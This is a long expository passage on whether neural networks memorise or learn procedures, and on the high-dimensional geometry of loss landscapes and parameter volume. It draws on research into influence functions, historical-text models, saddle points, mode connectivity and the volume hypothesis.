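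The researchers studied the 7-billion-parameter and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command R. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations. For each question, they ranked the same 5 million training documents of 512 tokens each, a total of about 2.5 billion tokens.

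They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. For factual questions, they found it in 55 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For reasoning questions, they found it twice for the smaller model and never for the larger.

The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed a method instead. The slope of a line is

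$$m = \frac{y_2-y_1}{x_2-x_1},$$

and documents that gave this formula or a program for it were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. Documents from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming, appeared near the top ten times as often as their share of the data would predict.

A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, as one would expect if the model had learned a method from it. For most factual questions, there was no such correlation. The researchers also tried questions that looked like the reasoning ones but required no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. Some of the remaining correlation came from how the steps were laid out.

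Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised "7 − 4 = 3" from thousands of pages wouldn't depend much on any one of them either. The correlation between questions is harder to explain by memorised sums, since different questions use different sums.

The 5 million documents were also only a small sample of the training data, and the full set might contain a few rare documents that include the reasoning answers and had a large influence. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the sample did contain many answers that had little influence. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to single steps in lower-ranked documents. But they found only three such answers for slopes and equations, so the absence of answers from the top 500 is much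 weaker evidence for those questions.

The estimates cover only the neuron layers, treat attention as fixed, and leave out the fine-tuning data. They also apply to whole written solutions, so the documents may have taught the models how to set out the steps rather than how to do each calculation. Influence estimates can show which documents mattered, but not whether the weights hold one general method or many heuristics.

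*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) tested the effect of such data directly by training transformers on sequences generated by simple algorithms before teaching them other tasks. Different kinds of sequence improved different skills, which supports the view that models can learn procedures from worked examples and reuse them.

### Models trained only on old text

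If a model trains only on text from before a certain date, later discoveries can serve as new problems. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an "Einstein Test" for human-level AI. The novelist Robin Sloan describes the version Hassabis often gives, in which a model trains on text up to 1911 and then has to formulate general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

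Several such models exist, but none has come close to passing. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text from before 1931. Sloan asked it whether electric circuits might correspond to the logic of George Boole, a link that became a foundation of computing later in the 1930s. It answered, "I think not." Sloan says this isn't a fair test, because talkie hasn't been trained to reason at length.

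Michael Hla trained a smaller model on text from before 1900 and tested whether it could work out modern physics. The model had 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* It produced a few remarks that resembled later ideas about light, but it also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers. Even the good remarks are doubtful evidence, because the model was fine-tuned on answers written freely by modern language models, which could have passed on modern ideas (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026, *A Language Model from 1913*).

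Luo and colleagues tried to keep later text out of TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. The example answers used in fine-tuning could contain only words from an old source passage, apart from a short list of words like "the". Some later text got in anyway, because library records sometimes give a journal's first year as the date of all its volumes. As a result, the model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Another model, Talkie, correctly named the American president of 1936.

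Leaks can also be more common than they appear. By a lenient standard, one version of TypewriterLM gave correct information about 20.3 per cent of events before its cutoff and 0.6 per cent of events after it. If it recalls leaked events as readily as events before the cutoff, about 3 per cent of the later events were in its training text.

These models are also too weak for their failures to show much. TypewriterLM correctly answered 27.9 per cent of a set of harder school science questions, when guessing would get about 25 per cent. Old books provide far less text than the web, and modern tests disadvantage the model further. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in nineteenth-century prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while that of the modern model Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2 to 54.0 per cent. Part of Qwen3-4B's original score had therefore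 depended on familiar wording.

### A proof that nobody had

A model can't have learned the solution to an unsolved problem from its training text, because no text contains it. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists it among several AI-assisted results from the same ten days.

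The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The first version had 17 million lines, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared five days later. The model can't have retrieved either version from its training data, although it could draw on known theorems and methods.

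Alpöge guided Claude's approach until, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). VentureBeat describes a similar division of labour in AI-assisted research generally, with people choosing the problems and supplying the first strategies. The proof is therefore evidence only of what the model could do with an expert's direction.

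Even so, a store of separate answers couldn't have produced it. A patchwork of heuristics is harder to rule out, because Lean rejects wrong steps, so a system can try many candidates and keep those that pass. Its heuristics must suggest a right step reasonably often, but it doesn't need an exact algorithm for finding proofs.

### Where the procedure runs

A model can carry out a procedure inside its weights, in the text it writes, or in a tool such as a Python interpreter. When Llama 3 8B has to give a sum as its next token, the whole calculation must fit into one pass through its 32 layers. When a model writes out its working, it can use each intermediate result as input for the next step, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of steps.

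To add long numbers in base 9 by writing out the steps, a model needs to store only the 81 sums of two digits, the rule for carrying, and the order of the steps. The order of the steps is still a learned algorithm, but it is much simpler than one for adding the full numbers in a single pass. If the model can run Python, its weights only need to hold a way of turning the question into code.

Writing out steps doesn't always help a model. It raised GPT-4's score on base 9 arithmetic from 23.4 to 38.6 per cent but lowered its score in base 8 from 82.3 to 60.2 per cent. Tools can hide a weakness, as when Phi-2's trouble with large numbers disappeared once Python did the arithmetic. A high score on a mathematics test, or a proof that Lean has checked, is therefore evidence about the whole system, including any written steps and tools. Finding out what the weights can do by themselves requires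 a test that allows neither.

### Guessing at missing facts

Models that help to prove theorems can still be poor at recognising which facts they don't know. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59 per cent. This means that, of the questions it didn't answer correctly, the model gave wrong answers to 59 per cent and declined to answer the rest. If it answered 40 of 100 questions correctly, it would give about 35 wrong answers and decline about 25 times.

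A database with no entry for a museum's founding year returns nothing, but a language model can always produce a year, and what it has learned about museums in general makes some years more plausible than others. It has to learn separately when to answer "I don't know." More reasoning rarely supplies the missing year, and there is no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to reject a wrong guess.

Not every model guesses this often. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the rate measures only what a model does when it has no right answer to give, so a model that knows few facts can have a low rate if it declines often enough. A model can also decline questions it could have answered, as Claude Sonnet 4 may have done on Li's obscure facts.

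## Why intuition fails in spaces with very many dimensions

Whether a network learns a rule or stores answers depends partly on where training takes it in parameter space. People usually picture that space as a landscape of hills and valleys, which has only two horizontal dimensions. Much of what is true of such a landscape does not hold in a space with a trillion dimensions.

### Directions and distances

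To pick a random direction in a space with $N$ dimensions, flip a coin for each coordinate and write down 1 or −1. To find the cosine of the angle between two such directions, multiply their matching coordinates, add up the products and divide by the two lengths. The products are also 1 or −1 at random, so they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about $\sqrt N$. Each length is $\sqrt N$ too, so

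$$|\cos\theta| \approx \frac{\sqrt N}{\sqrt N\,\sqrt N} = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}.$$

In three dimensions this cosine is 0.58, which corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees. In a trillion dimensions it is one millionth, and the angle is within a ten-thousandth of a degree of a right angle.

In a space with a trillion dimensions, at most a trillion directions can all be at exact right angles to one another. If cosines of up to 0.001 are allowed, more than $10^{100{,}000}$ directions can fit. Unrelated directions are usually so close to orthogonal that even an overlap of 0.10 is large. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues measured that average overlap in their model with 20 million parameters, where two unrelated directions typically overlap by about 0.0002.

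Distances are also misleading. If you change each of a trillion weights by 0.001, up or down at random, the total distance moved is $0.001 \times \sqrt{10^{12}} = 1{,}000$ by Pythagoras' theorem. Changing a single weight by 1,000 covers the same distance and would probably ruin the network. But the random change moves the network only about 0.001 along any one direction chosen in advance, including the directions in which the loss rises steeply.

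The effect of changing a trillion weights at once depends heavily on the signs of the changes. Suppose the loss is equally sensitive to every weight, and each weight changes by the same small amount. If every change has the sign that lowers the loss, the effects add up. If the signs are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the total is about a millionth as large. Training therefore needs the gradient, because a random step of the same length barely changes the loss.

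### Volume

Stretching a shape by a factor $r$ in all $N$ directions multiplies its volume by $r^N$. A ball with 99 per cent of the original radius therefore has $0.99^N$ of the original volume. In three dimensions that is 97 per cent. In 1,000 dimensions it is 0.004 per cent, so 99.996 per cent of the volume lies in the outer 1 per cent of the radius.

Random starting weights also lie in a thin shell. Suppose a program draws a trillion weights from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. Zero is the most likely value for each weight, but the network as a whole starts about $0.02 \times \sqrt{10^{12}} = 20{,}000$ from the point where all weights are zero. This distance varies by only about 0.014 from one random start to the next.

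A region that is twice as wide as another in each of $N$ directions has $2^N$ times the volume. For a trillion dimensions, that factor has about 301 billion digits. Factors this large can make the volume hypothesis seem plausible, which holds that training finds whichever kind of solution fills the most space. Small differences in many directions can also outweigh large ones in a few. For example, a region that is twice as wide as another in 100 directions but 1 per cent narrower in 10,000 others has far less volume, even though the 100 wider directions alone multiply its volume by about $10^{30}$.

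### The coin-flip argument

Someone who walks downhill usually ends up in a nearby hollow rather than the lowest valley. Sejnowski (2020) recalls in *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence* that, contrary to intuition, the networks of the 1980s rarely got trapped like this during training. Their error hardly changed for long periods and then dropped sharply.

The usual explanation starts from critical points, where the slope is zero in every direction. At a local minimum, the loss curves upward in every direction. At a saddle point, it curves upward in some directions and downward in others, as at a mountain pass, so there is a way down. In $N$ dimensions, the matrix of curvatures, called the Hessian, has $N$ eigenvalues, which give the curvatures along $N$ perpendicular directions. If a coin flip decided the sign of each eigenvalue, the chance that all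 were positive would be $2^{-N}$. That is 1 in 1,024 for ten dimensions and about 1 in $10^{30}$ for a hundred. In a trillion dimensions, practically every critical point would be a saddle.

The argument is flawed because the curvatures in different directions aren't independent. Linear regression with squared error has a bowl-shaped loss with no downward curvature anywhere, even with a trillion weights. So the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine whether a loss curves downward in some direction.

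Independence matters even when the landscape is random. Easther, Guth and Masoumi (2016), in *Counting Vacua in Random Landscapes*, studied this for cosmology, where a minimum would correspond to a possible vacuum state of the universe. Their results, with a formula from Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, give three very different estimates of how many critical points are minima:

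| Assumption | 5 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent coin flips | 1 in 32 | about $10^{-30}$ |
| A smooth random function | 1 in 35 | about $10^{-37}$ |
| A table of curvatures filled at random | 1 in 7,100 | roughly $10^{-1{,}200}$ |

The last estimate is so low because the eigenvalues of a random table repel each other. In a table with two rows, $a$ and $b$ on the diagonal and $c$ in the other two cells, the gap between the eigenvalues is $\sqrt{(a-b)^2+4c^2}$. The gap is zero only if both $a=b$ and $c=0$, which is unlikely. In a large table with $N$ rows, the eigenvalues therefore spread out on both sides of zero. Forcing them all to have the same sign pushes about $N^2/2$ pairs closer together, so the probability of this happening falls as $e^{-0.2747N^2}$.

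The curvatures of an actual function are more constrained than the random table implies. For example, peaks and dips must alternate along any straight line. Easther and colleagues argue that such constraints make minima far more common than they would be under the random table, though still exponentially rare.

### Saddle points in theory and experiment

In a better version of the argument, the odds that a direction leads down depend on the loss. *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2014) explains a result that Bray and Dean derived for random functions in 2007. At a critical point, the curvatures form a semicircular distribution. Halfway between the lowest and highest loss, the semicircle is centred on zero, so half of the directions lead down. At lower losses, it shifts towards positive values, until at the lowest loss all the curvatures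 are positive. Nearly all local minima are therefore close to the lowest possible loss, where getting stuck does little harm.

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues looked for this pattern in small networks trained on shrunken images (*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, 2014). They searched for critical points with Newton's method, which uses the curvature to estimate where the slope will be zero. At critical points with higher loss, more directions curved downward. The distribution of curvatures shifted as predicted, although it wasn't a semicircle.

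Other researchers compared networks to spin glasses, which are models of magnets with random interactions between their atoms. Huang and Deng point out in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) that this analogy relies on assumptions, such as independence between variables, that nobody has verified for practical networks.

Another problem is that the experiments may not have found critical points at all. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, showed that methods like Newton's can stall where the slope isn't zero. One of their examples contains the function $x^4/4-3x^2+9x$, whose only critical point is at $x=-3$. A practical version of Newton's method can settle instead near $x=\sqrt2$, where the slope is about 3.3 but the curvature is zero. Frye and colleagues found similar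 places in a deep network, and these showed much the same relation between loss and downward directions as the earlier studies had reported.

In the toy network with two weights, the loss $(uv-3)^2$ has a saddle point at $u=v=0$. Raising both weights from there lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it. Gradient descent that starts near this saddle leaves it slowly because the slopes are tiny. This is the slow start in the learning curves that Saxe and colleagues calculated for deep linear networks, and it delays training without stopping it.

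*High-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) describes a solvable landscape on a sphere in $N$-dimensional space, whose critical points are all saddles or peaks except the lowest point and its mirror image. Measured from the sphere's centre, the saddles are at right angles to the lowest point, and a random starting point is nearly so. The landscape has only $2N$ critical points, so saddles can dominate even when there aren't exponentially many of them.

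### Traps in two-layer networks

Some networks do have bad local minima, and researchers can now describe them exactly. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) studied a "student" network that learns to copy a fixed "teacher" with 17 hidden neurons. The loss is the average squared difference between their outputs over all possible inputs, so there is no training set to memorise. A student with 17 hidden neurons can match the teacher perfectly.

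The researchers derived exact equations for the points where the slope is zero, then solved them by assuming that the neurons fall into two groups. They also simulated training from 10,000 random starts. In the traps they found, some of the student's neurons point the opposite way from the teacher's:

| Where training ended | 17 neurons | 18 neurons | 19 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
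| One neuron reversed | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Two reversed | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| Three reversed | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| Four reversed | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

The neurons that point the right way adjust to offset the error from the reversed ones. Turning a reversed neuron around would then increase the loss at first, so gradient descent leaves it reversed.

Adding a neuron with zero weights doesn't change what the student computes, but it adds new directions to parameter space. Earlier work proved that the loss can curve downward along some of these directions, which turns a minimum into a saddle. This is consistent with the simulations, in which a trapped 17-neuron student returned to the trap after a small random push, but a student with a spare neuron moved away. Some traps with two or more reversed neurons survive in the wider network, in a form that doesn't exist in the narrower one.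 The success rate also depends on the training method. In a separate comparison, plain gradient descent found the perfect match from 77.5 per cent of starts with 19 neurons, and from 99.5 per cent when it also trained the output weights.

The equations for the traps don't depend on the number of inputs, so the 17-neuron student still has them with a million inputs and 17 million weights. If the coin-flip argument held here, the extra dimensions would have removed them. Having more neurons than the task needs does remove most of them.

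Large language models are far more complicated than this, and no comparable analysis of their minima exists. But they don't seem to end training in a local minimum. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) found that the loss of a language model with 150 million parameters still curved downward in some directions late in training.

### Distant networks with identical behaviour

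The neurons in a layer have no natural order. If you swap two of them, along with their input and output weights, the network computes the same function. A layer with 512 neurons, like the one in Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network, has more than $10^{1{,}166}$ possible orderings, and each is a different point in parameter space.

These points are far apart. After a thorough shuffle, nearly every position holds a weight unrelated to the one it held before. For a trillion weights with a typical size of 0.02, the shuffled copy is at a distance of about $\sqrt2 \times 20{,}000 \approx 28{,}000$ from the original.

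A tiny network shows why one can't simply average two such copies. Suppose it uses ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, to compute

$$\text{ReLU}(w_1x)+\text{ReLU}(w_2x).$$

With weights (1, −1) or (−1, 1), the network computes the absolute value of $x$. Halfway along the straight line between these two solutions, both weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every $x$.

A third neuron lets the network move from (1, −1, 0) to (−1, 1, 0) without any error along the way, much as a third glass lets you swap the contents of two full ones. First, the −1 moves gradually from the second neuron to the third, which gives (1, 0, −1). The output stays the same throughout because the two neurons' shares always add up to −1. Then the 1 moves from the first neuron to the second in the same way, and finally the −1 moves from the third to the first.

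### Low-loss paths

Since 2018, researchers have found curved paths of low loss between many pairs of separately trained networks. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports such paths between networks that had learned addition modulo 97. Along these paths, the loss never rose above 0.0015 and accuracy never fell below 99.85 per cent. The networks at the two ends of a path may well use different frequencies, since the frequencies depend on the random starting weights. The networks in between would then mix two versions of the procedure.

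Finding a path between two networks proves only that those two are connected, though the researchers conjecture that all good networks for this task are. Huang and Deng describe a more general proof by Nguyen. It shows that in sufficiently wide networks with activation functions like ReLU, all the parameter settings with a training loss below any given value form a single connected region.

Where Nguyen's proof applies, a path of low training loss connects a network that has memorised its training data to one that has learned the rule, because both have a training loss near zero. The two networks are therefore not in separate basins of the training loss, and only the loss on new data would distinguish them.

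Straight paths are much rarer. They usually fail in the original coordinates, as *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) explains, but often appear once researchers account for symmetries. In 2022 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering the neurons would be enough to make them appear. Git Re-Basin, a method that matches up the neurons of two networks, supported this. But according to *BUMP* (2026), it worked only in networks with a particular kind of normalisation and 16 to 32 times the usual width. Later work extended the result to other kinds of network.

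Transformers have further symmetries, because one can rotate some of their internal lists of numbers and adjust the weights to compensate. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, allowed for a wider set of symmetries and found straight paths with little or no rise in loss between separately trained GPT-2 models. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that the rise also stayed low for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, but was much higher for OLMo-7B. OLMo-7B is almost the same size as the largest of these Pythia models, so something other than size, such as training data or starting weights, must explain the difference.

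### How pictures mislead

Researchers draw a loss landscape by plotting the loss along a line or plane in parameter space, which leaves out almost every direction. *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard, 2026) reviews the common choices, which include random directions, directions of high curvature and planes through several trained networks.

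Saddle points are especially hard to see in random slices. Suppose the loss at a critical point in a million-dimensional space has a curvature of 1 in 990,000 directions and −1 in the other 10,000. A random line has a small component in every direction, so the curvature along it is close to the average, 0.98. Practically every random slice therefore shows a bowl, even though the loss falls in 10,000 directions. A slice through two trained networks can mislead in the opposite way, by showing a ridge between them that a curved path would avoid.

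How sharp a minimum appears depends on how the weights are scaled. In the toy network, the greatest curvature in any direction at a point with $uv=3$ is $2(u^2+v^2)$. This is 12 if both weights are $\sqrt3$, but about 180,000 at $u=0.01$, $v=300$. These two networks give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well, although flat solutions are often said to generalise better. Measuring sharpness by relative changes in the weights avoids this problem, since raising $u$ by 1 per cent increases the loss to 0.0009 in both networks.

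The sharpness of a finished network also depends partly on training settings such as the step size. In a bowl with curvature $\lambda$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the distance grows if $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20. When each step uses the full data set, the greatest curvature typically rises to this limit and then hovers around it, a state called the edge of stability. Meterez and colleagues found that their language models also trained at such an edge, although when batches were small, their randomness determined where the edge lay.

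Plots of the training path can also mislead. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and researchers often use the first two to plot how the weights moved. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analyzed what this method does to a random walk in many dimensions. The steps are nearly at right angles to each other, so by Pythagoras' theorem the distance between any two points on the walk is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of steps between them. Almost all such walks therefore have nearly the same shape.

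In a long random walk, the $k$-th principal component follows a cosine wave with $k$ half-cycles and accounts for $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variation, which is 61 per cent for the first component and 15 per cent for the second. Plotted against each other, these two components form a smooth parabola that looks like a deliberate turn. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed the training of two real image classifiers and found the variation spread over the components much as in a random walk with a steady drift. Finding that a few components hold most of the variation therefore does not show that training used only a few directions.

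In many dimensions, a random walk in a bowl stays at a nearly fixed distance from the bottom instead of settling there. An error of 0.001 in each of a trillion weights puts a network 1,000 away from the minimum.

### Which summaries are sound

Some summaries become more reliable as the number of dimensions grows, because random errors cancel. The distribution of curvatures is one of them. A large model's Hessian $H$ is too big to store, but multiplying it by a single direction $v$ requires only two gradients:

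$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(\theta+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

The formula compares the slopes a small distance $\varepsilon$ on either side of the network. Granziol and Juarev (2026) used it in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* on models with up to about 100 billion parameters. The Lanczos algorithm repeats such products to estimate how many directions have each level of curvature. Meterez and colleagues used 1,200 products per estimate and found that one random starting direction was enough, because it contains a nearly equal share of every large group of directions. In their tests on artificial examples, the method closely recovered the known curvatures.

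Trained networks typically have a few directions with high curvature and a great many with almost none. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, traces this pattern to a nearby, highly symmetric configuration. Symmetry forces many curvatures there to be zero or equal, and moving away from that configuration splits them into clusters.

Granziol and Juarev found that common shortcuts for estimating curvature can be badly wrong in language models when they ignore the interactions between different blocks of weights. K-FAC, which Merullo and colleagues used to choose what to delete, usually ignores these interactions. The best evidence for their edit is therefore the measured drop in recitation, not the curvature estimates behind it.

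A summary can also be tested by how well it predicts. Meterez and colleagues replaced the loss with a quadratic bowl fitted at one point in training, then continued training on the bowl. When they did this 90 per cent of the way through a run with medium-sized batches, the bowl predicted the fall in the real loss to within 10 per cent for the next 8.4 per cent of the run. When they did it at the halfway point, the prediction failed almost immediately. A bowl is therefore a reasonable picture of the region training crosses near the end, but not of the whole landscape.

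Restricting training to a few random directions can also put an upper limit on the description length of a network that can do a task. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard describe experiments in which networks still learned well when training could adjust only their position within a small random subspace. Suppose a network with a million weights learns its task using 1,000 random directions. A short program can regenerate the starting weights and the directions, so rebuilding the network takes only that program and 1,000 numbers. At 16 bits each, the numbers take 16,000 bits, compared with 16 million for the full list of weights. Such a network could have learned a rule or a compact set of heuristics, but it can't have stored 100,000 bits of unrelated facts.

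## How much of the parameter space each kind of solution fills

Networks that fit the same training data equally well can behave very differently on new data. In 2022 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed that networks that generalise fill much more of the low-loss part of parameter space than those that don't, which is why training usually ends at one that does. If this volume hypothesis is right, almost any method that lowers the loss should find such a network, even guessing parameters at random, and the design of the network matters more than gradient descent.

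### Why random weights favour simple functions

A single neuron is enough to show the effect. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible functions of two such inputs, and the neuron can compute 14 of them. If the two weights and the constant are random numbers between −1 and 1, the functions have very unequal shares:

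| Function | Share of weight settings |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 27.1% |
| Always 1 | 27.1% |
| Copy the first input | 4.2% |
| 1 only if both inputs are 1 | 2.1% |
| 1 only if the inputs differ | 0% |

The two constant functions take up more than half of the space, and none of the other twelve takes up more than 4.2 per cent. Choosing weights at random is therefore very different from choosing a function at random.

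The effect is far stronger in larger networks. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes work by Pérez and colleagues in which the shares of different functions varied by orders of magnitude and fell roughly exponentially as a function's description got longer. Researchers call this simplicity bias.

Redundancy helps to explain it. Imagine a network with 1,000 on-off switches instead of weights. If some behaviour depends on only 20 of them, the other 980 can be in any position, so one setting in $2^{20}$ (about a million) produces it. A behaviour that depends on 500 switches has a share of only $2^{-500}$. Taking minus the logarithm of the share recovers the number of switches that matter:

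$$L = -\log_2(\text{share of the weight settings}).$$

If randomly drawn starting weights produce a behaviour with probability p, describing that behaviour takes −log₂ p bits for someone who already knows the network's design and the distribution of its starting weights. A behaviour that fills more of the parameter space, weighted by that distribution, is therefore a shorter hypothesis under minimum description length.

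Simplicity bias would let even random guessing find a solution that generalises. Suppose the correct function fills $2^{-50}$ of the parameter space, so that finding it takes about $10^{15}$ guesses. A function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs gets 500 random training examples right with a probability of $0.9^{500}$, or about $10^{-23}$. The chance of guessing such a function that fits all 500 examples before guessing the correct one is less than one in ten million. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of guesses, and the number of weights doesn't enter the calculation.

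Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. Generalisation depends on the new data as well as the network, so a large volume can't guarantee it. If the right answers followed no simple rule, the functions that fill the most parameter space would be wrong.

### The volume around one trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume around a trained network, which they call the anchor. Another network is in the anchor's neighbourhood if every network on the straight line between the two makes nearly the same predictions as the anchor. They measure this difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical predictions, and usually set the limit at 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits).

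The local volume is the probability that random starting weights fall inside this neighbourhood. Ordinary volume wouldn't work, because some weights have no effect. For example, if one pixel is blank in every test image, the weights attached to it can take any value, so the neighbourhood is infinitely long in those directions.

To estimate the volume, Scherlis and Belrose pick a random direction from the anchor and search for the distance $r$ at which the predictions differ by the limit. They repeat this for 100 to 3,000 directions. In a space with $N$ dimensions, the ordinary volume is

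$$V = V_{\text{ball}} \times \text{average of } r^N,$$

where $V_{\text{ball}}$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. A further factor accounts for the distribution of the starting weights.

The estimate for Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, is one in $10^{3.6\times10^8}$, a number written as 1 followed by 360 million zeros. Scherlis and Belrose compare this to correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

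This corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per parameter. A shorter description exists, since a file that stores each weight in 16 bits is less than half as long. Part of the excess may come from weights that training moved to values the starting distribution rarely produces. The sampling method also underestimates volumes.

### Why sampling misses most of the volume

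Raising $r$ to the power $N$ gives enormous weight to rare long directions. Suppose a network has a million weights, and that one direction in a billion reaches 1 per cent farther than the others. Those directions contribute

$$\frac{1.01^{1{,}000{,}000}}{10^9} \approx 10^{4312}$$

times as much volume as all the rest. A sample of 3,000 directions will almost certainly contain none of them, and even a sample a thousand times as large would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including one.

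The result is a lower bound on the volume, and therefore an upper bound on the description length. The estimate is correct on average over all possible samples, but that average depends on samples almost nobody will ever draw, so it is normal to underestimate the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. The probability of overestimating it by a factor of $k$ or more is at most $1/k$, so an overestimate by a factor of $10^{100}$ is practically impossible.

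Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They find these directions using the record of past gradients that the training method Adam already keeps. This raised the estimates considerably, but nobody knows how close they are to the true volumes.

Another experiment tested whether networks that generalise badly have smaller volumes. It compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, one trained in the usual way and one "poisoned" by rewarding it for mistakes on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data, but the poisoned network ended up with a smaller estimated volume. Its volume was the larger of the two for much of training, then fell below the other's after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network also began to do much worse on new images.

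This fits the volume hypothesis, but the comparison is between two lower bounds, so the true order could be different. It also covers only one neighbourhood of each kind, whereas the hypothesis is about the total volume of all networks that generalise and all that don't. Many small neighbourhoods can add up to more volume than one large one.

### Guessing against gradient descent

The volume hypothesis also makes a claim about training. Let $A$ and $B$ be two groups of networks with low training loss, such as those that generalise and those that don't. Scherlis and Belrose split the odds of ending in one rather than the other into two parts:

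$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \log\frac{V_A}{V_B} + \log\frac{d_A}{d_B}.$$

Here $V$ is the volume of a group and $d$ is how densely training fills it. In the strongest version of the hypothesis, the density term is zero, and training amounts to drawing a network at random from those that fit the data. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. When the loss is shaped like a bowl, for instance, gradient descent approaches the bottom much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, so it doesn't fill the bowl evenly. They find reasonable a weaker version in which the volume term is larger than the density term.

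The direct test is to guess. Chiang and colleagues drew random weights until a network fitted a small training set, and reported that such networks generalised about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. They collected 2,000 networks by each method, all of which correctly classified 16 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 7:

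| Method | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues had used starting weights between −1 and 1. These are so large that the network's outputs are extreme, and once all 16 answers are right, the loss and its slopes almost vanish. Training then stops with the boundary between the two digits very close to some of the examples. Guessing isn't affected, because making all the weights in a layer larger doesn't change which digit these networks choose.

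Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from guessed networks that already fitted the training data. This improved the networks' accuracy on new images in almost every case. The best networks must therefore fill only a small part of the region with no training errors, but gradient descent still reaches them.

Wider networks generalised better after gradient descent but not after guessing. Adding layers made guessed networks generalise worse, while trained ones either got worse or stayed the same. But guessing limited these experiments to two classes and at most 32 training examples. A random yes-or-no function has a one in 4.3 billion chance of fitting 32 examples, so guessing soon becomes impractical for larger sets.

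### Density estimates with more data

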